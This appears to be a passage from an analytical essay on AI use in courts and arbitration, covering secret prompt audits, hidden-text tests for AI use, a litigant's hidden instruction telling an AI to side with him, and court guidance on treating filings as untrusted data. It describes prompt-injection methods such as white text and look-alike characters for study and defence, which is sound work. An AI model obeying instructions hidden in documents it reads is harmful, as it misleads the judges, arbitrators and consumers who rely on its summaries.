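In dispute resolution, a litigant would also need to be able to challenge the question that the forum put to the model. An expert for each side could inspect the prompt in confidence, as experts inspect trade secrets in lawsuits. Each expert could also do a few recorded test runs inside the sealed system, for example with a disputed recital removed.

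The organisation that runs the system shouldn't also control the list of approved fingerprints because, as Bicakci recognises, that would be a conflict of interest. The forum would also need to change its models and prompts regularly. Bicakci accepts that people could infer how a system behaves from enough results, and a company with ten thousand disputes would have enough. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator creates a similar risk more directly, by letting a party consult the AI Arbitrator's reasoning before filing a case.

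### Hidden text meant to detect AI

If a decision-maker doesn't disclose its use of AI, a party may be tempted to find out secretly. Suppose a consumer suspects that an arbitrator will let a chatbot write the award, as the petitioner alleged happened in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. She may have no other way to find out, so she hides a neutral instruction in her filing that asks for an unusual word in any output.

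Nogacki advises firmly against hidden tests, arguing that the Connecticut court punished Matthew Elliott for exactly this, whatever the intention. The comparison is imperfect because Elliott's text also told the AI to agree with him. But Judge Spader objected to secret communication with a decision-maker, and a hidden test is also secret. Spader also rejected Elliott's claim that he was auditing the court. If good motives were an excuse, anyone caught with a hidden instruction could make the same claim.

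Even a neutral test can cause harm. If an instruction like Collu and colleagues' made an AI use Cyrillic look-alike letters in a contract summary, a search for "liability" might miss the word. A company could also use such a test to find out which customers rely on AI, then send them a form tuned for AI readers.

Nogacki would leave detection to institutions that announce it in their rules. The organisers of ICML 2026 were enforcing their own rules when they hid prompts in papers to catch reviewers using AI, but they did it secretly. A rule requiring arbitrators to disclose their use of AI would remove the consumer's main reason to hide prompts.

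### What courts and arbitral bodies require now

Recent court rules mostly concern what people produce with AI. Ireland's High Court has required verification of AI-generated material in civil proceedings since 1 September 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes requiring a declaration only when someone has used AI to generate evidence. Connecticut's rules, in force since June 2026, have the same focus, as Nogacki notes in discussing Elliott's case.

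Arbitration guidance focuses on disclosure, and much of it is optional. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) offers template agreements and procedural orders on AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Ciarb's guidelines also cover sanctions for failing to disclose AI use. These include adverse inferences, in which the tribunal draws a conclusion against the party that withheld the information.

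The law firm Freshfields describes other guidance that suggests disclosing the tool's name, version and settings, the complete prompt and the output where appropriate. This is close to Arbel and Hoffman's list, but Freshfields expects parties to resist disclosing their internal use of AI. In New Zealand, NZDRC's *Practice Note* imposes no automatic duty to disclose routine use. If a party relies on an AI analysis, the tribunal may ask about the tool, its purpose and how the party verified the result, but the note's list of possible disclosures doesn't mention the prompt.

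In Brazil, a note by Rondônia's state court, TJRO (2025), addressed malicious commands in documents in November 2025, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ) approved national guidance the following June. Under the CNJ guidance, courts should treat filings, attachments and metadata as untrusted data. They should separate suspicious content, such as white text, from what a person can ordinarily see. They should keep the suspicious content away from the model, but preserve it, record where it came from and let a person review it.

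Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes a legal AI product, CoCounsel, that reads only the visible page, so hidden instructions never reach the model. Without a record of those instructions, a user of such a tool would not learn of the attempt either.

The CNJ also recommends fixed formats for AI output. A summary might list the main facts, the disputed points and the uncertainties, with a page reference for each. The CNJ accepts that this won't catch every hidden instruction, because a summary can look impartial and still reflect one.

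This guidance would treat a contract filed as evidence as an attachment. If the contract contained a visible directive, the court's system could still pass that text to the model, but should present it as data, not as a command. This offers little protection against a framing cue, which is dangerous because the model treats it as data. The guidance also covers only courts and leaves binding rules for later.

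Smith (2026) writes in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that in litigation, the person most likely to use AI to read a document is the other side's solicitor. He reports that AI providers admit they can't certify that a document is free of injected instructions, and he advises solicitors never to rely on an AI summary of someone else's document without checking the original. Consumers who use AI because they lack the time or training to read a contract can't easily follow that advice.
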